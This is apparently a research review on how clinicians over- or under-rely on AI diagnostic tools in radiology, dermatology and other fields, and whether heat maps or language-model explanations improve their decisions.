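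The 60-point drop among inexperienced radiologists combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, because the study had no readings without AI for comparison, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. If these radiologists would have rated 60% correctly on their own, correct suggestions added about 20 points and wrong ones took away about 40. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that did measure accuracy without AI, and wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below that baseline.

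In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings when they worked alone, but in only 7 of 30 when they saw the marks. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. With so few readers, the result for the very experienced group may be partly due to chance, but the type of task may also matter. An expert can look at a marked blood vessel and see that it is normal, whereas a suggested category for a whole mammogram doesn't indicate a specific spot to check.

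Clinicians can also be influenced by the absence of an AI prompt. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers found a median of 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. Eye-tracking showed that they looked at those cancers less often and for less time when using the AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The readers seem to have taken the missing prompt as a sign that nothing was wrong, as clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues may have done with a withheld score. The breast readers had better grounds for doing so, because their tool had assessed the image and flagged nothing, while the tool in the other study had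 withheld its assessment.

### Physicians trained to question the tool

Hospitals often respond to such findings by proposing training. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half, chosen at random, received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

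Three reviewers scored each physician's reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in. Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of an error, because the second group also had three cases with sound advice. If those physicians did as well as the others on the sound cases, they lost about twice the average difference on the flawed ones, or between 23 and 28 points. Some of them may never have seen the errors, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT.

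The trial shows that this training was not enough to protect physicians, but not that it was useless. Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, and untrained physicians might have done worse. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) also cites work suggesting that language models benefit physicians more when combined with AI training. But a course can only teach physicians how often models make mistakes and what those mistakes look like, not which three of six cases contain one.

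*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial of such a clue, in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light, which the researchers derived from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The rating did not explain ChatGPT's answers, so showing physicians where to look harder can apparently help even without reasons. Because the trial tested both cues together, it cannot show how much each contributed.

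### Radiologists who set the tool aside

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) spent ten months in 2019 observing radiologists at a large American teaching hospital for *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*. They recorded more than 1,000 diagnoses in three departments, each with its own AI tool. All three tools used neural networks, had good published results and did not explain their results to the radiologists. The radiologists formed their own opinion before opening the tool's result, which differed from their opinion in most cases. This made them less certain, and the departments handled the uncertainty differently.

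The lung specialists investigated when the tool circled a spot on a CT scan that they had not marked as a nodule (a small growth that may be cancer). They zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and compared earlier scans. One radiologist accepted two of three unexpected circles and rejected the third. The specialists regularly changed their minds, and they felt more confident even when they overruled the tool. When the tool failed to load one afternoon, one of them put the case aside and phoned a technician, then reluctantly finished without it.

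The breast specialists mostly dismissed their tool's marks after a cursory look. They each assessed more than 100 patients a day, in under three minutes per patient, so one extra minute per patient would have added an hour and forty minutes to the day. The tool flagged many harmless spots, and the radiologists had come to see checking them as a chore. They also felt unable to use its negative results, because the lack of a mark didn't justify cancelling a biopsy when something on the image worried them.

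The third department used an AI tool to estimate children's bone age from a single hand X-ray. Its radiologists were enthusiastic about the tool at first, but its estimate roughly matched theirs in only about a third of cases. It also gave ages such as 11 years and 8 months, while they worked in whole years from a textbook and could not see how anyone would justify the extra months. When the tool disagreed with them, they could only recheck the same X-ray and textbook, and they rarely changed their answer. The algorithm could have produced a map of the image areas that mattered most to its estimate, but the hospital had not installed that feature.

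Lebovitz and colleagues could not establish whether the radiologists were right to ignore the tools, because they had no data on long-term patient outcomes. In published tests, the bone-age tool agreed with specialists in over 95% of cases on whether a child's development was normal. Many of the disagreements about bone age in months may therefore have made no difference to that verdict, in which case ignoring them would have been harmless. The lung department shows that professionals can make good use of an opaque output if they can test it against images they already have. It doesn't show that explanations are unnecessary, and the researchers argue for developing them.

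### Giving the prediction too little weight

Clinicians can also consider a prediction but adjust their own judgment too little. In an experiment with professional radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*) found that AI predictions did not improve performance on average, whereas information about the patient did. They attribute the lack of improvement to radiologists giving the predictions too little weight and wrongly treating them as independent of what they had seen themselves.

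A simplified formula shows what each mistake does:

final odds = starting odds × own evidence × (AI evidence)^*w*

Here *w* is the weight the radiologist gives the AI, and 1 is the correct weight if the two pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose the starting odds of pneumonia are 1 to 1. The radiologist's own reading favours pneumonia by 3 to 1, and the AI's prediction counts against it by 9 to 1. With full weight, the final odds are 3 × 1/9, or 1 to 3, which is a 25% chance of pneumonia. With *w* at one half, the final odds are 3 × 1/3, or 1 to 1, and the radiologist puts the chance at 50%.

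Suppose the radiologist's reading and the AI's output each put the odds of pneumonia at 3 to 1. If the two were independent, together they would make the odds 9 to 1, a 90% chance. But both come from the same X-ray, and if the AI has picked up the same shadow as the radiologist, the chance is still 75%. The same radiologist can therefore be too stubborn when the tool's output differs from their own reading and too confident when it matches.

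*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also reports that people kept giving weight to their first assessment even though the AI was often more accurate. But a prediction can also displace information that only the doctor has. In the chest X-ray experiment in *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, radiologists without AI gained most from a patient's clinical history in cases where it was most valuable. When they saw an AI prediction alongside the history, this relationship reversed.

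Physicians using language models have also missed out on good advice. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which 50 physicians worked on complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression or prompted the model badly. The trial did not test either explanation.

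### False alarms and overridden alerts

An alert interrupts clinicians whether or not they asked for advice, and many alerts are wrong. Sánchez cites an independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial tool that hundreds of US hospitals had adopted before anyone outside the company evaluated it. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the model identified 33% of cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and raised no alert in 83% of stays without sepsis. About 12% of its alerts were correct.

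Those figures imply that about 66 of every 1,000 stays involved sepsis. The model would have flagged 22 of them and missed 44, while raising about 159 false alarms. A doctor who overrode all 181 alerts would be right 88% of the time but would also dismiss the 22 correct ones. A high override rate alone is therefore poor evidence of under-reliance. Hospitals also need to know how many overridden alerts were correct, which a doctor who sees alerts one patient at a time can hardly tell. Sánchez suggests that override rates might serve as a safety indicator, but only after researchers have validated them.

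*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined overrides in routine care, using a tool that checks scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists accepted the tool's negative results more readily than its positive ones. Most such scans show no clot, so this difference would partly be expected even if radiologists ignored the tool. Follow-up scans, which are more informative, supported radiologists more often when they had diagnosed a clot the tool missed than when they had rejected a clot it reported. Some of the rejected findings may therefore have been real, although treatment can dissolve a clot before the next scan.

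Disagreement between the radiologists and this tool fell sharply at first and then levelled off. The researchers acknowledge that this could reflect either learning or automation bias. Radiologists would disagree with the tool less if they had learned where it was reliable, but also if they had stopped checking its output.

### What pushes clinicians each way

Early experience with a tool probably affects later reliance, with correct suggestions increasing it and false alarms reducing it. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before any wrong ones, while the breast specialists whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed had spent years checking marks that turned out to be false alarms. However, every radiologist in the experiment saw the same initial run of correct suggestions, so the results can't show how much of the over-reliance it caused.

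Time pressure makes checking harder, and a doctor who doesn't check uses whatever answer is already available. The breast specialists had formed an opinion before opening the result, so they kept it. A doctor with no opinion yet is more likely to accept the tool's. This would explain why lack of time can lead doctors either to reject correct advice or to accept wrong advice, but it is an inference from comparing different studies. None of these experiments varied both workload and the order in which doctors saw the advice.

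Interviews with trainee general practitioners fit this account. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (Dreher, Sauer and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 17 trainees in Germany, 15 of whom used AI at least several times a week. Nine used it to check an assessment they had already made. Seven thought that general practitioners were especially tempted to accept its answers, because they cover a broad field and often have no colleague to ask. Three said it had strongly influenced them. One said that noticing a mistake takes "a certain amount of knowledge". Lack of such knowledge is also a reasonable explanation for why inexperienced radiologists did worst when given wrong suggestions.

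Clinicians may lose that knowledge as they use AI. Sánchez reports a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland who examined patients' bowels for precancerous growths. They found growths in 28.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months before their clinics introduced AI detection, and in 22.4% of those they did without it in the three months after. The study was not randomized, so a change in the mix of patients could account for some of the fall. If the loss is real, experience will protect clinicians less in departments that have used AI for a long time.

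Clinicians are responsible for the outcome, which gives them a reason to examine the case themselves. One lung specialist told Lebovitz and colleagues that "at the end of the day, you're still responsible", and asked how anyone could trust the machine that much. Dratsch told RSNA, the radiologists' professional society, that making users feel accountable for their decisions can reduce automation bias. But feeling responsible doesn't guarantee that clinicians will check a tool's answers, since 14 of the 17 German trainees said the decision remained with the physician, and some of those 14 still worried about accepting answers too easily.

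The law may not consistently favor either following or rejecting a tool's recommendation. Sánchez notes that a clinician who follows a wrong recommendation could be liable for misdiagnosis, and one who rejects a correct recommendation could be liable for disregarding available information. An unexplained score makes both choices hard to defend because the tool gives the clinician no reasons to accept or rebut. Sánchez supports the advice that clinicians record their own reasons for agreeing or disagreeing.

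### Evidence from ordinary practice

The largest test for copying in real consultations found no sign of it. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals to use a chatbot before seeing a specialist or to see the specialist directly. The chatbot took a medical history and sent the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The 111 specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each report, and their consultations were 28.7% shorter than those without a report.

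The researchers then tried to tell from the doctors' notes which patients had used the chatbot, and did no better than chance. They also found no significant difference in any of five parts of the notes, from history-taking to treatment plans. They call this "compelling evidence against the direct adoption" of the chatbot's content.

The result makes wholesale copying of the chatbot's style or habits unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence about over-reliance. A specialist who copies a correct diagnosis writes the same thing as one who reaches it independently, so only the chatbot's mistakes could distinguish the two, and the researchers did not plant any. Doctors' notes that contained enough to compare agreed with the chatbot's report more than nine times in ten. That could mean the chatbot was usually right, the doctors relied on it, or both.

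Breast screening offers a better check for over-reliance on AI, because cancers that doctors miss are often diagnosed before the next appointment. In the Swedish MASAI trial of about 106,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. If radiologists had relied too heavily on the AI's all-clears, more cancers should have appeared between screenings, but the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some radiologists may still have made mistakes by following the AI, but any such harm did not outweigh the benefit in this programme.

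### What experiments with prepared cases leave out

Experiments with planted errors can show that clinicians follow wrong advice, but not how much harm this does in a hospital. That also depends on how often the tool is wrong. From the results of Dratsch and colleagues, the expected accuracy of inexperienced radiologists with a tool that errs in a share *e* of cases is:

79.7 − 59.9*e*

This calculation gives 61.7% at the experiment's error rate of 30%, and 76.7% at an error rate of 5%. It assumes that radiologists follow rare errors as often as common ones, but they might follow rare errors more often, because a tool that is nearly always right gives them little reason to stay alert.

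Prepared cases also remove much of what might help a clinician notice a mistake. Participants can't examine the patient again, ask a colleague or wait for another blood test, and a wrong answer harms no one. But they usually have only one task and no other patients waiting, so the experiments may overstate some risks and understate others.

The choice of outcome can also hide an effect. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainee radiologists rated breast images and recommended next steps with AI estimates, some of which were misleading. The misleading estimates did not significantly reduce the accuracy of their BI-RADS ratings, but made their recommendations worse. In 19.4% of the cases that trainees rated correctly despite a misleading estimate, they changed their management recommendation to follow it. Similarly, Jabbour and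 colleagues found a significant rise in omissions only when they looked at treatment. Researchers who record only the diagnosis could therefore conclude that clinicians resisted wrong advice, even when that advice would have led to the wrong care.

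## Whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

Clinicians who see only a score follow some wrong predictions and dismiss some correct ones. Showing them the reasons for the score could reduce both errors if the reasons help them tell correct predictions from wrong ones. But an explanation might just persuade clinicians to follow the tool more often, whether it was right or wrong, and their average accuracy would still rise if the tool was usually right. To distinguish these effects, researchers need to report results separately for correct and wrong predictions. They also need to compare explained predictions with the same predictions unexplained, because a comparison with unaided clinicians would not separate the benefit of the explanation from that of the prediction.

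### Heat maps and a deliberately biased model

Before their study of abstention, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested explanations with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). The patients again had acute respiratory failure. Each clinician judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and COPD were in two patients without AI and then in six with it. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six, and models that the researchers had deliberately biased made the rest. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps that coloured the parts of the chest X-ray that most influenced each prediction.

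The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over. Researchers had trained it to predict age, then presented it as a predictor of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted the bones, whose density falls with age, rather than the lungs. The maps correctly showed what the model relied on, so a clinician who understood them had good reason to ignore the prediction.

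Clinicians working without AI were 73.0% accurate. The table shows their accuracy with each kind of prediction and the change from that baseline, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals.

| Predictions | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% (+2.9; 0.5 to 5.2) | 77.4% (+4.4; 2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% (−11.3; −15.5 to −7.2) | 63.9% (−9.1; −13.2 to −4.9) |

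With the biased model, the maps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points of accuracy lost, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even a benefit at the top of that interval would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without the tool. The standard model improved accuracy slightly, and the maps added about 1.5 points to that gain.

The Hospitalist reported that biased predictions mainly reduced specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed diseases the patients didn't have. Jabbour told the publication that the team had expected participants to notice the fault, because the maps showed the model relying entirely on areas unrelated to the disease.

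To benefit from such a map, a clinician has to know what the colours mean, see that they are in the wrong place, and conclude that the score is worthless. Many participants may not have been looking for a fault. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds of them were unaware that AI could be systematically biased with respect to patient demographics.

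### Written explanations of skin diagnoses

A written explanation may seem easier to use, because the reader doesn't have to interpret colours. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared four ways of presenting an AI's diagnosis of a skin photograph. All participants saw the AI's prediction, and the researchers assigned each person at random to see it with one of the following:

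- only the model's confidence in the prediction
- a heat map of the photograph
- similar photographs with the same diagnosis
- a paragraph of reasons written by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

In one experiment, 623 lay people each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten and wrong on two. On average, it raised their accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with each display.

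| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanations helped most when the AI was right and did most harm when it was wrong, so they seem to have made people more compliant rather than better at spotting errors. Their overall benefit depends on how often the AI is wrong. If it errs in a share *e* of cases, the change in accuracy is:

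13.4(1 − *e*) − 21.1*e* = 13.4 − 34.5*e*

For the bare prediction, the same calculation gives 8.6 − 23.2*e*. Written explanations are therefore better on average than the bare prediction until the AI is wrong about 42% of the time, by which point both displays do more harm than good. A developer who measured only average accuracy would choose the written explanations. But average accuracy is a poor guide when the AI's mistake is a missed melanoma, because written explanations make each mistake more likely to mislead the user.

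GPT-4V wrote these paragraphs to support predictions that a separate image model had already made, so they were not faithful explanations. In one case the image model had mistaken an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma. GPT-4V's paragraph pointed out the mole's asymmetry, a recognised warning sign of melanoma, so a lay reader had little reason to doubt the conclusion. Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, the advantage of written explanations over visual ones was most noticeable among explanations with low ratings.

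### Whether physicians resisted the wrong diagnoses

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians did a harder task. For each of 12 photographs, they typed up to three possible diagnoses from the whole range of skin disease. The AI was correct about 79% of the time. Without it, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct in 11.5% of cases. The AI's prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, compared with 17.7 for the written explanation.

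In an MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. Their average performance was highest in that condition, but the 8.1-point gap between the prediction alone and the written explanation was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse with the explanation to 4.4 points better. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that written explanations made physicians less accurate, though it gives no sign that they improved accuracy.

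Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whether or not they came with explanations. Xu told MIT News that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and can check the AI against it, whereas a lay person may use the explanation to form an initial opinion.

The physicians' low starting accuracy weakens this evidence, however. A physician who replaces their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice without becoming less accurate. Relative self-reliance, the measure Schemmer and colleagues proposed, excludes such cases. The 153 physicians saw about 380 wrong predictions. If they would have diagnosed 11.5% of those cases correctly unaided, only about 44 decisions could have tested whether they kept a correct diagnosis when the AI was wrong, and those were spread over four displays.

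To test the effect of expertise on the same task, Xu and colleagues also recruited 320 medical students, who were more deferential than the physicians. The researchers called participants deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. That definition covers people who copy the AI, but also people who can't diagnose the cases the AI gets wrong. Deferential physicians had been less accurate than the others before they saw any AI advice. Some of the difference between students and physicians may therefore reflect differences in diagnostic skill rather than a greater readiness to follow the tool.

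Written explanations did appear to help physicians judge their own accuracy. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. A physician who can tell that a diagnosis is uncertain can refer the patient to a dermatologist, although the experiment did not allow referrals.

### Text and heat maps on the same X-rays

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared written and visual explanations. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each assessed 80 X-rays, 20 with each of four displays: the AI's finding alone, with a heat map, with a written explanation, and with both. The AI was wrong in 30% of cases.

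Average accuracy across all the X-rays did not differ significantly between the displays. But when the AI was wrong, participants who saw only a written explanation were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those who saw a heat map and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, participants who saw only the written explanation were more accurate than either of those groups, because they tended to agree with the AI regardless.

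Three radiologists rated how factually correct each explanation was, separately from whether the AI's finding was right. An explanation can describe an X-ray accurately and still support the wrong conclusion. In one example, the AI's finding of bleeding into the air sacs of the lungs was wrong, but the radiologists rated its explanation highly. When a wrong finding came with a highly rated written explanation, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the finding than when it had no explanation.

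A poor explanation can help clinicians notice that a finding is wrong. When good explanations accompanied correct findings and poor ones accompanied wrong findings, participants who saw both text and a heat map were 6.3 points more accurate than those who saw no explanation. When the quality of the explanation did not match the correctness of the finding, heat maps reduced accuracy by 4.9 points. Making every explanation more factually accurate could therefore make the tool's remaining mistakes harder to catch.

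Participants also spent longer on X-rays with a text explanation, averaging 42.8 seconds per image compared with 36.0 seconds without an explanation. For a doctor who reads 100 images a day, the difference would add about 11 minutes.

### One diagnosis, a list of five, or step-by-step reasoning

The form of a written explanation can also matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with brief justifications, or step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis.

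For each format, the table shows GPT-4's accuracy, the radiologists' gain in percentage points over the group without AI, and how often they adopted GPT-4's diagnosis. For the list, GPT-4's accuracy and the adoption rates refer to its top-ranked diagnosis. Where the table gives a range, the rate depended on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain | Adopted when right | Adopted when wrong |
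|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 91–94% | 30% |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant, and it was 7.2 points larger than the gain with a single diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). This is some of the best evidence that explanations can improve specialists' decisions, but asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses. It got 16 of the 20 cases right with step-by-step reasoning and 15 when it gave a single diagnosis, and the extra correct answer could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points.

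Spitzer and colleagues checked in two ways whether the benefit of step-by-step reasoning came from reading the reasons or from getting better diagnoses. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were correct, step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage over the other formats. When they included only cases in which GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were equally right or wrong in every format, the advantage was no longer significant. Radiologists were then 94% accurate with the reasoning, 96% with the list and 90% with the single diagnosis. The researchers point out that this second check excludes the cases in which AI support made the most difference. It is therefore unclear how much of the benefit came from the reasons and how much from the better diagnoses.

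One interpretation is that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify GPT-4's mistakes. The adoption rates support this only in comparison with the list. Compared with a single diagnosis, the reasoning seems mainly to have encouraged radiologists to accept correct diagnoses, since they adopted wrong ones about as often with either. There were also only four wrong diagnoses in the step-by-step group, which had 23 members. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so in this experiment they had more to gain from following it than from questioning it.

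The tool's list of five possible diagnoses led radiologists to adopt far more wrong diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that such a list may look complete, so doctors choose from it and stop thinking of alternatives. Doctors commonly draw up similar lists themselves to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early, and a developer could easily have assumed that the tool's list would have the same effect.

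### Whether the clinician decides first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's answer. Half made their own diagnosis first, then saw the AI's output and could revise. The others saw the output from the start, then reconsidered their diagnosis with it hidden. Final accuracy was similar in the two groups, differing by half a point among lay people and two points among physicians. Neither difference was statistically significant.

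More participants were deferential when the AI's answer came first. Among lay people, the share rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points, which was not significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in those who saw written explanations. But the 153 physicians were divided among four displays and two orders, so each group had only about 19 people, and that increase amounts to three or four of them.

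Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Spitzer and colleagues, however, cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved physicians' accuracy if they came before the physicians had formed a hypothesis, but helped little afterwards. Both views are plausible, because a doctor who has already decided is harder to sway, whether the suggestion is right or wrong. Deciding first therefore makes most sense where the tool's errors would do serious harm and the doctor can diagnose reasonably well without it.

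### More detail on the screen

In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) had 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists and oncologists, classify breast images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians assessed ten images without AI, then ten with each of four increasingly detailed AI displays. The AI was about 81% accurate.

| What the AI showed | Clinicians' accuracy |
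|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 73.6% |
| Probabilities of the three diagnoses added | 74.1% |
| Location of the tumour added | 66.3% |
| Confidence in the location added | 66.8% |

All four displays led to better results than working without AI, but adding the tumour's location reduced accuracy by about seven points. The most detailed display took clinicians longest, and they found it harder to understand than the diagnosis alone. They also agreed with the AI less when using this display, so they may have rejected some correct diagnoses. With the location alone, their agreement did not change. The study didn't separate correct from incorrect AI diagnoses, so it can't show which errors increased. Every participant saw the displays in the same order, so fatigue could explain some of the decline.

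*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) reports that high confidence scores substantially increased trust but led to over-reliance and lower accuracy. By contrast, the traffic-light ratings shown to AI-trained physicians improved their reasoning, but other language models produced those ratings. A tool's own confidence score may be a worse guide because a model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer, though no experiment has compared the two directly.

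In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. They normally measure the head, but here they had to judge by eye. Each assessed 65 images alone, then with the model's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanation showed parts of earlier images that the model had matched to parts of the new one.

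Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the estimate, and to 14.3 when they also saw the explanation. The second drop was not statistically significant, and the effect of explanations varied widely between participants. Six became more accurate, two of them by about seven days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days.

One of the two participants who improved most agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards. The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so following it almost every time was a good strategy, whether or not this participant understood the explanations. The other improved as much while still agreeing with the model on only about a third of images. A participant whose error rose by 4.4 days had stopped looking at the model's estimates, and wrote that the explanations had "made me lose interest in what the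 algorithm thought".

Age, experience and prior opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit from explanations. Participants who found them helpful tended to improve, but they gave that opinion afterwards, so a hospital could not use it to decide in advance who should see explanations.

### Why the results differ

Expertise probably matters, but it doesn't reliably protect clinicians against bad advice. Lay people had little to check the skin explanations against, and medical students deferred more than physicians did. Yet experienced radiologists adopted most of the wrong diagnoses that GPT-4 listed first, and hospital clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues overlooked heat maps that the researchers considered obviously wrong.

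An explanation also needs to refer to something the clinician can check. Two papers describe "dermatologist-like" explanations of melanoma, which use the specific terms of the field. A specialist who reads that a mole has an irregular border can look at the border. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) reports that 76 dermatologists were 79.9% accurate with plain AI predictions and 82.7% accurate with explanations added, a significant improvement, although 20 of them did worse. The sonographers' explanations were harder to check because they relied on visual similarity, while the sonographers were used to working with measurements and anatomical landmarks. One complained that the highlighted areas "often bore no relationship to the test image".

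Written explanations misled lay people and non-specialist doctors more than pictures did, perhaps because fluent prose makes a conclusion seem better supported than it is. Length alone doesn't explain why text misleads. GPT-4's lists and step-by-step reasoning were similar in length, averaging 209 and 189 words, yet radiologists were far more likely to adopt a wrong diagnosis from a list.

Finally, average results depend on how often the AI is wrong. Based on lay people's results in the skin study, written explanations would raise accuracy by about 12 points if the AI erred in 5% of cases and lower it by about 4 points if it erred in half. Jabbour and colleagues used biased predictions for half the AI-assisted patients, while the AI in the skin study was wrong about a fifth of the time or less. Two experiments could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about an explanation even if people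 responded to it the same way.

The language models in these experiments are also several generations old. Newer models probably make fewer diagnostic errors, so persuasive explanations would help more on average, unless clinicians also became less alert to the remaining errors.

### What clinicians report and what they do

Clinicians' opinions of an explanation poorly predict its effect. In the study by Kayser and colleagues, participants liked written explanations best and ranked heat maps last, below no explanation at all. They also thought the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with written explanations, although the two were equally accurate. Yet the written explanations were the ones that misled them when the AI was wrong. In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists found the three formats about equally helpful, although accuracy differed greatly between formats.

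Trust and behaviour can also change independently. In the 2024 breast study, added detail reduced clinicians' accuracy but did not significantly change their trust in the AI. In the study by Nicolson and colleagues, explanations made clinicians slightly more confident in their own estimates, but did not increase their trust in the model or bring their estimates closer to its estimates. Their willingness to use such a tool in practice fell from 4.3 to 3.5 on a five-point scale over the course of the study, even though the tool had made them much more accurate.

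*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) reports that explanations significantly increased dermatologists' trust and confidence compared with conventional AI. Those increases alone don't show that dermatologists used the AI more safely.

Clinicians may also want explanations for reasons other than catching errors. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), interviewed 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses in Australia about a tool that warns when a patient is likely to deteriorate. Explanations were important for establishing trust in a new tool and less so once clinicians knew it. The researchers also showed participants alerts, all of them correct, for which two explanation methods gave different reasons or ranked the reasons differently. The disagreement did not trouble them much as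 long as the alert was accurate. On a ward, though, a nurse doesn't know at the time whether an alert is accurate, and conflicting reasons might be a sign that it isn't, a possibility the interviews did not test.

### How consistent the findings are

Reviews of this research give different impressions, partly because they count different comparisons. Jackson and colleagues found 13 studies of how explanations affected clinicians' performance with AI. Explanations improved performance in five, worsened it in two and made no difference in six. Of ten studies of attitudes such as trust, four reported an increase, three a decrease and three no effect. Some of the decreases were desirable because the AI was explaining incorrect advice.

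*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) is more favourable, counting positive effects on diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies (68%) and increased trust or confidence in 24 of 33. However, many of the studies compared accuracy before and after clinicians received AI support. For example, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI support that included explanations, but this doesn't show how much the explanations contributed. The same kind of comparison in the ultrasound study would show a 9.2-day reduction in average error with explained AI, although 7.8 of those days came from the estimate alone.

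*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) covers 57 studies, of which 11 reported that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. Many of the other 46 may not have measured this. Three of the 11 also reported some over-reliance or a related bias, particularly when clinicians found the explanations highly reassuring or were short of time.

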